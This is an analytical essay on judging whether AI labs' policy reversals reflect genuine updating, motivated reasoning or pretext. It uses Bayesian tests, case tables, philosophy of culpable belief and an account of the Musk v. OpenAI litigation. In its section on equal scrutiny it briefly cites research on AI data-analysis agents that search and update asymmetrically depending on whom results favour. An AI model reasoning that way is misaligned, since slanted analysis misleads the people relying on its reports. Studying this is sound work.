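Almost nothing known about AI labs is that decisive, so likelihood ratios are more useful than labels. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) reworked an earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing the labeled tests with explicit Bayesian reasoning. Seven kinds of evidence are worth looking for in a lab's reversal.

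### Conditions named in advance

One test is whether the speaker said, before the reversal, what would change their mind. An investigator can then check whether it happened and whether the speaker changed position. This separates updating from both pretext and motivated reasoning, because someone who has committed to a condition can't choose afterward which evidence counts. If the condition was a change in circumstances, such as losing a donor, meeting it suggests that the reversal came from those circumstances rather than from a change in belief.

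A condition is weak evidence if it is vague or was almost certain to be met. A lab may also control how the condition is measured. For Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasive AI from medium to high, but nobody could score their answers because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic also changed a condition when it loosened its promise to pause. A company can have good reasons to revise a condition, but an investigator should record who could change it and how close it was to being met.

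### The order of events

To test timing, an investigator needs four dates: when the evidence appeared, when the financial interest arose, when the lab decided, and when it first gave its reason. A change that follows a funding gap rather than the evidence makes pretext and motivated reasoning more likely.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) adds a fifth date, the one on which the person began arguing for the position. A perfectly rational learner should reach the same conclusion from the same information, whatever order it came in. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against real ballot propositions. When people learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favor were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote yes than those arguing against. When they learned it before reading,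 the difference was nearly 12 percent.

In a companion study, people only judged the propositions, after hearing which party's politicians supported them, and the order made no difference. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters. Lab leaders also argue in public as part of their jobs, so it is worth finding out when they began.

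Timing is an unreliable test when new evidence and a new incentive arrive together, as they did for OpenAI in 2017. Labs also see some evidence months before the public does, and may decide to change position long before they announce it. A change that seems to come before the evidence may have followed a test result that nobody outside the lab has seen.

### Private reasons and equal scrutiny

If a lab gives the same reasons in private as in public, they are less likely to be a pretext, but the match is little evidence for or against motivated reasoning. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests as much, since it found that even people's private valuations were slanted. Messages written before a dispute are the most useful, because people write more carefully once they expect a lawyer to read them.

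To detect motivated reasoning, an investigator has to compare how people treated welcome and unwelcome results. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that analyze data, divides motivated reasoning into asymmetric search, where the analyst searches harder after an unwelcome result, and asymmetric updating, where she uses the same data differently depending on whom it favors. An investigator can reveal a bias by changing how a question is framed while keeping the numbers fixed, but needs a step-by-step record of the analysis to prove that the bias is motivated.

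A lab's records of its safety tests might show whether it checks unwelcome results more than welcome ones. Suppose it reran 12 of 15 failed tests but only 3 of 60 passed ones. This could be motivated reasoning, but it could also be reasonable, because if the lab's earlier models were safe, a failure is more likely than a pass to be a mistake. The comparison would be fairer if the lab reran tests by a rule fixed in advance, such as every failure and an equal number of randomly chosen passes, and if the people judging each test's method didn't know its result.

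### Old arguments and other consequences

Someone who has changed her mind because of evidence can usually say what was wrong with her old argument. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug can name the trial that persuaded her and explain why earlier trials missed the problem. If the circumstances changed instead, she can say that the old argument was sound but one fact is different now. Sutskever did something like this in 2017 when he explained why large computing clusters had once mattered less. Altman, however, didn't mention in his written testimony in 2025 that he had called for licensing two years earlier.

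This test is better at exposing careless pretexts than careful ones, because a good speechwriter can produce a thoughtful account of a change of mind that never happened. It can also be unfair to people who answer briefly in interviews. A written policy that replaces an earlier one is better evidence than an interview, because its writers had time to explain the change.

Someone who really holds a new belief should also act on it in ways that aren't profitable. A chief executive who comes to think that AGI is only a few years away has a reason to raise money, but also to spend more on security and to want oversight sooner. If she only raises money, she may be reasoning toward what she wants. But people rarely choose policies because of one belief alone, and she may have other beliefs that make oversight seem harmful.

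Those other beliefs also need checking. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for people who evaluate university access programs, advises that the more someone modifies an explanation to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to test the new version. This applies to critics as well as executives. A critic who attributes every profitable decision to greed and every costly one to public relations should say what a sincere lab would do differently.

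### Costs accepted

A sacrifice such as Anthropic's six-week delay may show sincerity, but only if an insincere person would have refused to make it. When Cheng and colleagues studied mortgage managers' homes, they recognized that selling a family home before a crash is expensive and hard to time, so even a manager who foresaw the crash might not have sold. They therefore also checked whether managers had avoided buying a second or larger home, a cheaper precaution. For lab employees, the equivalent might be declining to buy more shares.

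Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise "somewhat flimsy". As the headline suggests, people who are pessimistic about the housing market also want nice homes.

Bets are a cleaner test, but people with a stake in an outcome may bet to protect themselves, and an observer may mistake the precaution for a belief. Suppose a researcher who owns shares in a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress will stall. If it does, her shares will collapse, and each extra dollar will be worth twice as much to her. She should then be willing to bet on a stall at odds that imply a 33 percent chance. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows how to correct for this, and raises the possibility that some apparently self-serving beliefs are measurement errors of this kind.

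### Comparisons with other people

A single reversal rarely shows what the lab would have done without the money. Comparisons can help, most directly between people who see the same evidence but have different interests. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came close to this in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most of those at leading labs saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and former lab researchers were divided.

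Financial interest is one possible explanation for the gap, and the interviews contained others. Lab researchers had watched progress from the inside, and some said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. The academics had incentives too. One said that people who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample was also small. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, including seven current and four former lab researchers.

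Former employees are still a valuable comparison group because they share much of current employees' inside knowledge and early enthusiasm but no longer depend on the salary. A good comparison would use several groups with different biases.

| Group | What it shares with lab leaders | Interests of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees without equity | Inside knowledge, which goes out of date | Justifying their departure |
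| Academic AI researchers | Technical skill | Standing among skeptical colleagues |
| Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records | Public evidence | A reputation for accuracy |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Some internal data | Keeping their access to labs |
| Insurers that cover AI accidents | Claims and safety records | Charging more when customers are worried |

Disagreement with outsiders doesn't show that lab leaders are biased. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the leaders had seen unreleased models, so they may have had better information.

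A researcher could give each group the same unpublished safety report, with the names removed, and ask how much it changed their estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly measured how arguments shifted the views of 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry.

Comparing labs with one another is of limited use in telling updating from motivated reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They saw similar evidence and had a similar interest in government contracts, so their agreement fits both explanations.

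A stronger test is to find a moment when someone's interests change but the evidence does not. For example, OpenAI has cited competition with China as a reason to allow fair use of copyrighted work. Suppose it later licensed all the data it needed, so that a broad fair use rule would mainly help its competitors. If it then stopped making the argument, although nothing had changed in China, the argument probably depended on its interests. Such moments are rare because a company's interests seldom change without some news that also bears on the belief.

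Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a clean test has to manipulate the motive itself. A lab could do this cheaply by randomly assigning some staff a bonus that depends on a model's release, then having all the staff estimate the model's risks. The bonus would be tiny compared with the stock they own, so a null result would not prove much.

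The reverse design is to follow people whose interests stay fixed while the evidence changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers to the same question, asked twice about nine months apart. Panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Turnover can't explain these increases, because the averages include only people who answered both times.

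A lab's staff could answer the same question. If their average rose by 0.6 over the same months, three times the experts' increase, the public evidence would probably account for only part of the rise. Private evidence or a growing financial stake would have to explain the rest, and employees who had recently left could help tell the two apart.

Outside panels make mistakes as well. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how one of its underlying questions was framed. According to an automated summary of that report, the institute found only small differences between industry professionals and other experts. If that is right, working in the industry influences forecasts less than critics might expect, though most people in the industry don't work at a leading lab.

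### A worked calculation

Suppose a lab has reversed a policy, and an observer has ruled out changed circumstances as the explanation. She initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to updating, 0.4 to motivated reasoning and 0.2 to pretext.

She then learns that the new conclusion is profitable. She thinks an honest inquirer would have reached a profitable conclusion half the time, and a motivated reasoner or someone offering a pretext 95 percent of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.20 for updating, 0.38 for motivated reasoning and 0.19 for pretext. Dividing each by their total, 0.77, gives final probabilities of about 0.26, 0.49 and 0.25.

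Next she finds that the lab's leader had named a condition in advance and that the reversal came after it was met. She puts the probability of this at 0.4 if the leader was updating, 0.1 if the leader was a motivated reasoner and 0.05 if the reason was a pretext. The figure for updating is below one half because many honest people never name a condition. The same calculation as before now gives about 0.63 for updating, 0.30 for motivated reasoning and 0.07 for pretext.

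The result depends heavily on her inputs.

| What changes | Updating | Motivated reasoning | Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| She starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| An honest inquirer would reach the conclusion only 20 percent of the time | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| The condition was vague, so its probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
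| She finds no condition that was named and met | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Finding no such condition only lowers the probability of updating from 0.26 to 0.19. A clear condition that was met can therefore raise a lab's credibility much more than the lack of one lowers it.

The easiest mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. If the leader mentions the same condition in a blog post and an interview, and the observer multiplies by the same three figures again, the probability of updating rises to 0.88. It should stay at 0.63, because once she has read the post, the interview is about equally likely under every explanation. For evidence that is only partly independent, she has to estimate how probable it is under each explanation, given what she already knows. If she estimates 0.8 for updating and 0.6 for the others, the probability of updating rises only to about 0.69.

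The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, which they may not be. *2019 Addendum* (Collier, 2019), an update to Collier's guide to process tracing, recommends work by Zaks that describes several ways rival explanations can be compatible. When they are compatible, each of the three probabilities is best read more narrowly, as the chance that the explanation is the one without which the reversal would not have happened.

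### Records that outsiders already keep

Investigators don't have to start from nothing, because several groups already track what AI companies and their leaders predict, say and do.

Forecasting records come closest to a collection of conditions named in advance. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes grades for its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. A lab could keep a similar scorecard for its leaders' forecasts, but the wording would matter. In a forecast collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He says this later came true at Anthropic, but that doesn't establish whether it came true everywhere.

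The direction of a leader's mistaken forecasts is more revealing than their number. An honest forecaster should make some mistakes that favor the company and some that don't. Suppose 10 of 12 mistakes favored the company. If each was equally likely to go either way, 10 or more would favor it only about 2 percent of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, because one sincere overestimate of how fast AI will improve could produce all 10.

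Audits of what leaders say are harder to interpret. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) scored 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors on how far they treated technology as the best answer to social problems. Five of the seven scored higher in their later texts. Google's Pichai, for instance, wrote a balanced article in 2020 and a strongly enthusiastic one in 2025. But Pérez-Urbina warned that such shifts may reflect a different audience or occasion rather than a new conviction. This caution is especially relevant to Altman, whose score rose steeply between two texts from the same year.

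Counting the words a lab uses in public has a similar weakness, because it leaves out concerns raised in private. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's website rarely mentioned safety from 2016 to 2018, and that its safety vocabulary grew fivefold in 2023 and 2024. But Sutskever was already privately warning colleagues in 2016 about what could happen if OpenAI published everything.

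Researchers who track commitments compare them with what companies disclose about their conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and used published documents to score 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Apple lowest at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, and companies have reason to keep their security measures private.

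These scores don't measure sincerity, since a company can keep a promise for selfish reasons. Wang and colleagues also wanted companies to report whether their promises had changed anything they did. Tracking is most useful for catching reversals that nobody announced. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noticed that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the documentation it had apparently promised. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Each finding gives an investigator a date to compare with changes in the evidence and in the company's financial incentives.

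### The tests applied to six cases

The table below applies the seven tests to the main reversals. "For" means the evidence is more likely if the people involved were updating than if they were engaging in motivated reasoning or using a pretext, and "against" means the opposite. "None" means outsiders saw no condition or cost, and probably would have if there had been one. "Unknown" means the documents needed are private or don't exist.

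| Test | Scale | Publication | Advertising | Adult content | China | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions named in advance | None | Mixed | Against | None | None | Mixed |
| Timing | Mixed | Against | Against | Mixed | Against | Mixed |
| Private and public reasons | For | Mixed | Unknown | Against | Unknown | Unknown |
| Equal scrutiny | For | Mixed | Unknown | Mixed | Unknown | For |
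| Old arguments | For | Mixed | Against | Against | Against | Mixed |
| Changes elsewhere | Mixed | Against | Mixed | Unknown | Against | Mixed |
| Costs accepted | Mixed | None | None | None | None | For |

The first four cases concern OpenAI. The China column covers its reversals on military work and licensing, and the pacing column covers Anthropic's change of position in 2026. Most entries summarize several events, so a few need explaining.

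Altman had called advertising a "last resort", and OpenAI went ahead with it although that condition had arguably not been met. OpenAI had also said for years that it would publish less as AI became more powerful, but never how powerful. Amodei's conditions for slowing down were loose too. The entry for equal scrutiny on scale is based on OpenAI's researchers, who published the limits of their own scaling laws. There is less evidence about how its executives treated bad news. Anthropic is marked "for" on the same test because it let in evaluators who could contradict it.

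In the adult content column, the entry for private reasons is "against" because OpenAI only partly explained the March 2026 delay. That doesn't show that Altman's original argument about adult freedom was a pretext.

Changed circumstances can also produce an "against" result without any bad faith. For example, the timing of OpenAI's return to open weights counts against a change of belief about danger, but it fits Altman's argument about DeepSeek.

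Adding up the columns would count some evidence more than once. Three of the entries against OpenAI on advertising come largely from one fact, that its leaders changed their view as their spending plans grew and never explained what was wrong with the old one. Counting those entries separately would repeat the mistake of treating the blog post and the interview as independent evidence.

Most of these tests would be inconclusive for Google's withdrawal of its pledges on weapons and surveillance. The timing fits several explanations, and no lawsuit has revealed what the company's executives told each other.

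### How the tests can mislead

This difference in exposure makes the labs hard to compare. TASO repeats a useful example from the process tracing literature, in which a person feels in a pocket for change. If she finds none, there is almost certainly none there, because the search would have found it. Suppose that a pretext at OpenAI would have left a written admission, and that Musk's lawyers had a 50 percent chance of finding it. Their failure to find one halves the odds of pretext. If a similar admission at Google had only a 2 percent chance of becoming public, its absence lowers the odds by just 2 percent, so Google doesn't deserve a better reputation merely because fewer people have read its email.

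The documents that do become public are seldom a fair sample. OpenAI and Musk each chose documents that helped their own side, and leaks come from people who want something to change. An investigator should ask for the rest of a conversation before relying on one message, and give more weight to documents that hurt whoever released them.

Knowing how things turned out distorts judgment too. Sutskever's emails about computing power seem farsighted because he was right, and readers easily forget his failed forecast about robotics. One remedy is to give graders only documents that existed on the date of the decision and, where possible, hide the outcome. This is hard with famous cases, since most qualified graders already know what happened.

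Observers have motives too. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and that Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". Each knows the industry well and gains if people distrust the other. Journalists, campaigners and former employees can also become attached to a story about a company, and should apply the same tests to their own changes of mind.

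Suspicion can make an observer less accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster expected the best AI system to solve 62 percent of the problems on a cybersecurity test by the end of 2025, but the best system solved 82 percent. Forecasters likely guessed too low in part because many thought labs would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. The labs were less willing or less able to hide their results than those forecasters assumed.

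Finally, labs can learn to game the tests. Once people reward leaders for naming conditions in advance, a communications team can supply conditions that are certain to be met. If motivated reasoners and users of pretexts named and met a condition 35 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for honest leaders, then in the worked example a met condition would raise the probability of updating only from 0.26 to 0.29. Labs can produce accounts of old arguments and carefully worded internal memos just as easily.

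Tests that depend on outsiders are harder to fake. A lab can't easily stage the views of its former employees, and it can't prepare for an audit if the evaluators choose at random which decisions to examine. Equal scrutiny is also hard to fake, because a lab that only wanted to look sincere would still have to rerun its successful safety tests, and it might find that some of them were wrong.

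## Whether sincerity matters for accountability

If one of these tests shows that a lab's leader was sincere when she dropped a promise, people who relied on it may still want to blame her, ask the lab to make up for their losses, or distrust its next promise. Her sincerity affects each of these responses differently.

A man promises to drive his neighbor to the airport and doesn't turn up. If he wrote down the wrong day, he deserves less blame than if he decided to sleep in. He owes her the taxi fare either way, because he promised and she relied on him. Whether she should ask him again depends on how well he keeps his calendar, because if he often gets dates wrong, she can't rely on him even if he is honest.

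### The shipowner's right to his belief

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People had warned him that it might not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He talked himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages the ship had survived and trusting Providence to protect the families. He felt no worry as it sailed, and he collected the insurance when it sank.

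Clifford considered the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed that the ship was safe, but he had no right to believe it, because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

A chief executive might promise not to release any model until outside testers approve it, then come to believe that the tests miss the real dangers and drop the promise. If she first asked capable people to argue for keeping the tests and found their case weak, Clifford would probably accept that she had a right to her belief. If she consulted only the product team, which was waiting to launch, he would blame her even if the model turned out to be harmless.

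Clifford thought it was always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The philosopher William James replied in 1896 that some choices cannot wait for the evidence, and lab leaders do face choices like that. But his argument does little to excuse Clifford's shipowner, who could have had the ship inspected before it sailed.

A more lenient view is that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for it. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabeled it does harm but isn't to blame. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have shown how widely this principle can excuse people. If the executive honestly thought the tests were useless, she is to blame only if she was at fault for thinking so, perhaps because she never asked the people who disagreed. But she may have honestly thought she had asked enough people. Her critics then have to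 find an earlier fault, and so on until they reach a moment when she knew she was doing wrong. Rosen doubted that anyone could be confident of finding such moments. Motivated reasoners would escape blame especially often, since they don't notice that their wishes influence their beliefs.

Others reply that people are responsible for how they form their beliefs, even when they don't realize they are doing it badly. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He meant well, but he had neglected to read the medical journal that would have warned him. It is debatable whether he is to blame for the injury or only for the neglect, but his good intentions during the treatment don't settle the matter.

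This reply applies best to executives. The experiments on assigned roles suggest that few people can detect their own bias, so it would be unfair to blame a leader just for failing to notice hers. But she can know that people in her position tend to be biased, and she can take precautions, as a driver should after taking medicine that causes drowsiness. She also has staff, money and access to critics, which most people lack. How much she should check her beliefs depends on the stakes and on who would suffer if she were wrong. In the shipowner's case, it was mainly the passengers, because he was insured.

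### What a lab owes after breaking a promise

A person can drop a plan whenever she changes her mind, but if she has made a promise, she normally needs the other person to release her from it, even if she honestly believes the promise was unwise. This is awkward for a lab that has made a promise to the public, because nobody can release the lab from it.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short. The promise was part of a voluntary policy, so readers had some warning that it might change. But Amodei has described how the company's safety practices attract recruits, and some of them may have turned down other jobs partly because of that promise. Even if the revision was wise, Anthropic owed these people an explanation, and perhaps something to replace the protection they had lost. It did publish its reasons. Whether its leaders sincerely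 believed those reasons affects how much blame they deserve, but has little effect on what they owed the recruits.

### Where courts ask what someone believed

Sincerity matters most in promissory fraud, making a promise without intending to keep it. California courts reason that a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a person who makes one without that intention has misstated a fact. The lawyer H. Mark Madnick stresses in *The promise is the lie* (2026), a guide for litigators, that a broken promise alone is not enough to prove fraud. Court decisions in Justia's *CACI No. 1902. False Promise*, a page on California's standard jury instruction, also require the plaintiff to show that relying on the promise led to a loss.

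A leader who meant to keep her promise when she made it has not committed promissory fraud, whatever her reasons for dropping it later. This protects leaders who change their minds because of evidence as well as those who give up a promise purely for money.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a pharmacy company that had told investors, when it registered shares for sale to the public, that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks. The Court decided that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that says it believes it is obeying the law, without having asked a lawyer, could be liable even if its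 belief is sincere.

This comes close to Clifford's view. A shipowner who told investors he believed his ship was sound, but did not say that nobody had inspected it, could lose such a case without having lied.

The rule covers the registration statement for Anthropic's November 2026 offering. It doesn't yet cover OpenAI, which has not sold shares to the public. Private labs can still commit securities fraud when they sell shares, but investors must prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. Neither rule directly protects the public, because investors sue over money they lost, and a company that drops a safety promise may become more valuable.

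To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has to show that a claim would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant to deceive them. If ads did influence ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's sincere belief that they didn't would be no defense. A company that announces a change before acting on it is usually safer than one that changes its conduct first.

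People who run a charity must use money for the purpose it was given for. A sincere belief that another use would do more good doesn't release them, although California law lets a court excuse a trustee who acted reasonably and in good faith from some or all liability. These duties matter for OpenAI because of its nonprofit foundation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no comparable charitable parent.

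Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. A court will generally accept how their directors balance profit and public purpose if the directors were informed and disinterested, and owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. The law therefore largely disregards the financial stake that psychologists would worry about most.

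Anthropic's listing made such suits much easier to bring. At a private company, shareholders must together own at least 2 percent of the shares to sue over the balance, which would be about $26 billion worth at the roughly $1.3 trillion valuation in Anthropic's offering. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough.

| Type of claim | What matters about state of mind | Labs covered |
|---|---|---|
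| Promissory fraud | Whether the speaker meant to keep the promise when making it | All |
| Misleading opinion in a registration statement | Sincerity is not a full defense if the company left out important facts about the basis for the opinion | Anthropic since its offering |
| Securities fraud | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | All that sell shares, publicly or privately |
| Consumer deception | Intent is not required | All that sell to consumers |
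| Misuse of charitable assets | Good faith may reduce liability but does not excuse the breach | OpenAI |
| Neglect of a public benefit | Whether directors were informed and disinterested | Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began with claims that depended on sincerity but ended without a ruling on it. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and sued in August 2024. By January 2026 he was accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of trust that need not involve an intent to deceive) and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed all the claims against OpenAI to go to trial. The ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably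 side with Musk.

The fraud claim depended on what Altman and Brockman intended in late 2017, when OpenAI's founders were looking for capital. On September 20, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI. The next day, Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman said through Zilis, Musk's associate, that he would like to continue with it.

Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained, gave a less settled picture. That September he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also worried that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics" and the founders' ability to choose. On November 6 he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a b-corp three months later, "then it was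 a lie". He expected Musk to complain, "correctly", that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit, just without him. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Gonzalez Rogers thought these notes could be read as showing an intent to deceive. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff went further and called the assurances "knowingly false" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

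OpenAI published longer extracts the day after the ruling. By OpenAI's account, the November entry was about an offer that Zilis had relayed in October. Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and a ban on recruiting one another's staff. Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept these terms and later create a for-profit without him, so they never accepted them. In the longer extracts, Brockman planned to tell Musk instead that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. He also ranked his preferences: a for-profit with suitable controls, then a well-funded nonprofit, then leaving to start something else.

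Musk's side also shortened quotations. His filing used notes of a September 2017 call as evidence that he wanted OpenAI to remain essentially philanthropic. In the full notes, he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a philanthropic B-corp or ordinary corporation. The judge's summary of the facts also used the phrase "philanthropic endeavor" without this context.

OpenAI's reading explains the remark about lying better than Musk's does. Brockman wrote that a statement would be a lie and then drafted a more cautious one, so he seems to have been trying not to lie. But OpenAI also maintains that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a for-profit. If they did know, it is hard to see why Brockman expected Musk's complaint to be correct.

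According to Brockman's notes, he and Sutskever told Musk in November that they wanted to get more results and raise money in the nonprofit. That was apparently true, but it left out which structure they preferred. The journal is therefore better evidence of mixed motives and incomplete candor than of a plan to deceive. Someone who prefers a for-profit can sincerely agree to try a nonprofit first, without intending to break the promise, though he misleads people if he lets them think the nonprofit is his first choice.

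### What the jury decided

Musk gave up both fraud claims, so no jury weighed these readings as evidence of fraud. Reuters reported that the judge dismissed the claims at Musk's suggestion on April 24, 2026, three days before jury selection. Musk wanted to simplify the case and keep attention on OpenAI's charitable mission. His remaining claims against OpenAI could succeed even if nobody had lied to him.

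Musk's lawyers used Brockman's journal at trial anyway. One of them, Steven Molo, pressed Brockman about an entry calling it "morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also argued that Brockman's real motive was his stake in the company, by then worth $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's motives just as hard, portraying him as a jealous competitor.

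The main legal question was whether Musk had given OpenAI money for a specific purpose. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) explains that a gift creates a charitable trust only if the donor gives it for such a purpose. The judge's example was a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, rather than to the hospital in general. Musk maintained that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had given the money without conditions.

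Other private records concerned what OpenAI had done with its assets. After it created the for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this transfer. In March 2019 Altman wrote to Musk that investors understood they should never expect a profit. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for rights to as much as $20 billion. The return on its $10 billion investment in 2023 was capped at $60 billion, but the cap would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. A donor could judge whether these terms respected the original purpose without knowing what anyone at OpenAI believed.

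The claim against Microsoft depended on its state of mind, because a company that helps with a breach is liable only if it knew about the breach. One of Musk's exhibits was a March 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing".

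On May 18 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The deadlines depended on when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. That date could not be earlier than August 5, 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 5, 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim, or November 14, 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict immediately, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

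The jury therefore ruled on no one's knowledge but Musk's. It did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Brockman had been honest. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and took it to mean that Musk had held his claims back as a weapon against a competitor. But the jury decided when Musk should have known about his claims, not why he waited. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted wrongly by hiring away its staff.

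Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. If Musk did win, the most likely result would be further proceedings on the charitable trust, not a ruling that he was right about it. The fraud claims would probably stay out of the case because he chose to drop them.

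The verdict also suggests that gradual reversals are hard to challenge in court. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not tell the trust was broken until Microsoft's 2023 investment. The defendants pointed to earlier warnings, such as his own 2020 post that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. If an organization abandons a promise in small steps, a donor may have too little to complain about at first and then miss the deadline to sue while waiting for proof.

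Public officials can act where a private lawsuit fails, but they may choose not to. OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) reports that California's attorney general had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did review the 2025 restructuring, and they allowed it on conditions. One was that the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

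### Whether to ignore motive

The lawsuit is a good reason not to make accountability depend on motives. Musk's lawyers had a founder's private journal, years of emails, and sworn testimony from all the main participants, yet after 21 months of litigation there was still no official finding on whether the founders had been sincere. Outsiders will usually have much less evidence. The harm is also the same whatever the motive, since the passengers in Clifford's example would still have drowned if the owner had known the ship was rotten.

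Debates about character can also distract from more useful questions. Jurors heard hours of testimony about whether Altman was a liar and whether Musk was jealous, but resolving either question would not have shown whether a gift made in 2016 came with conditions.

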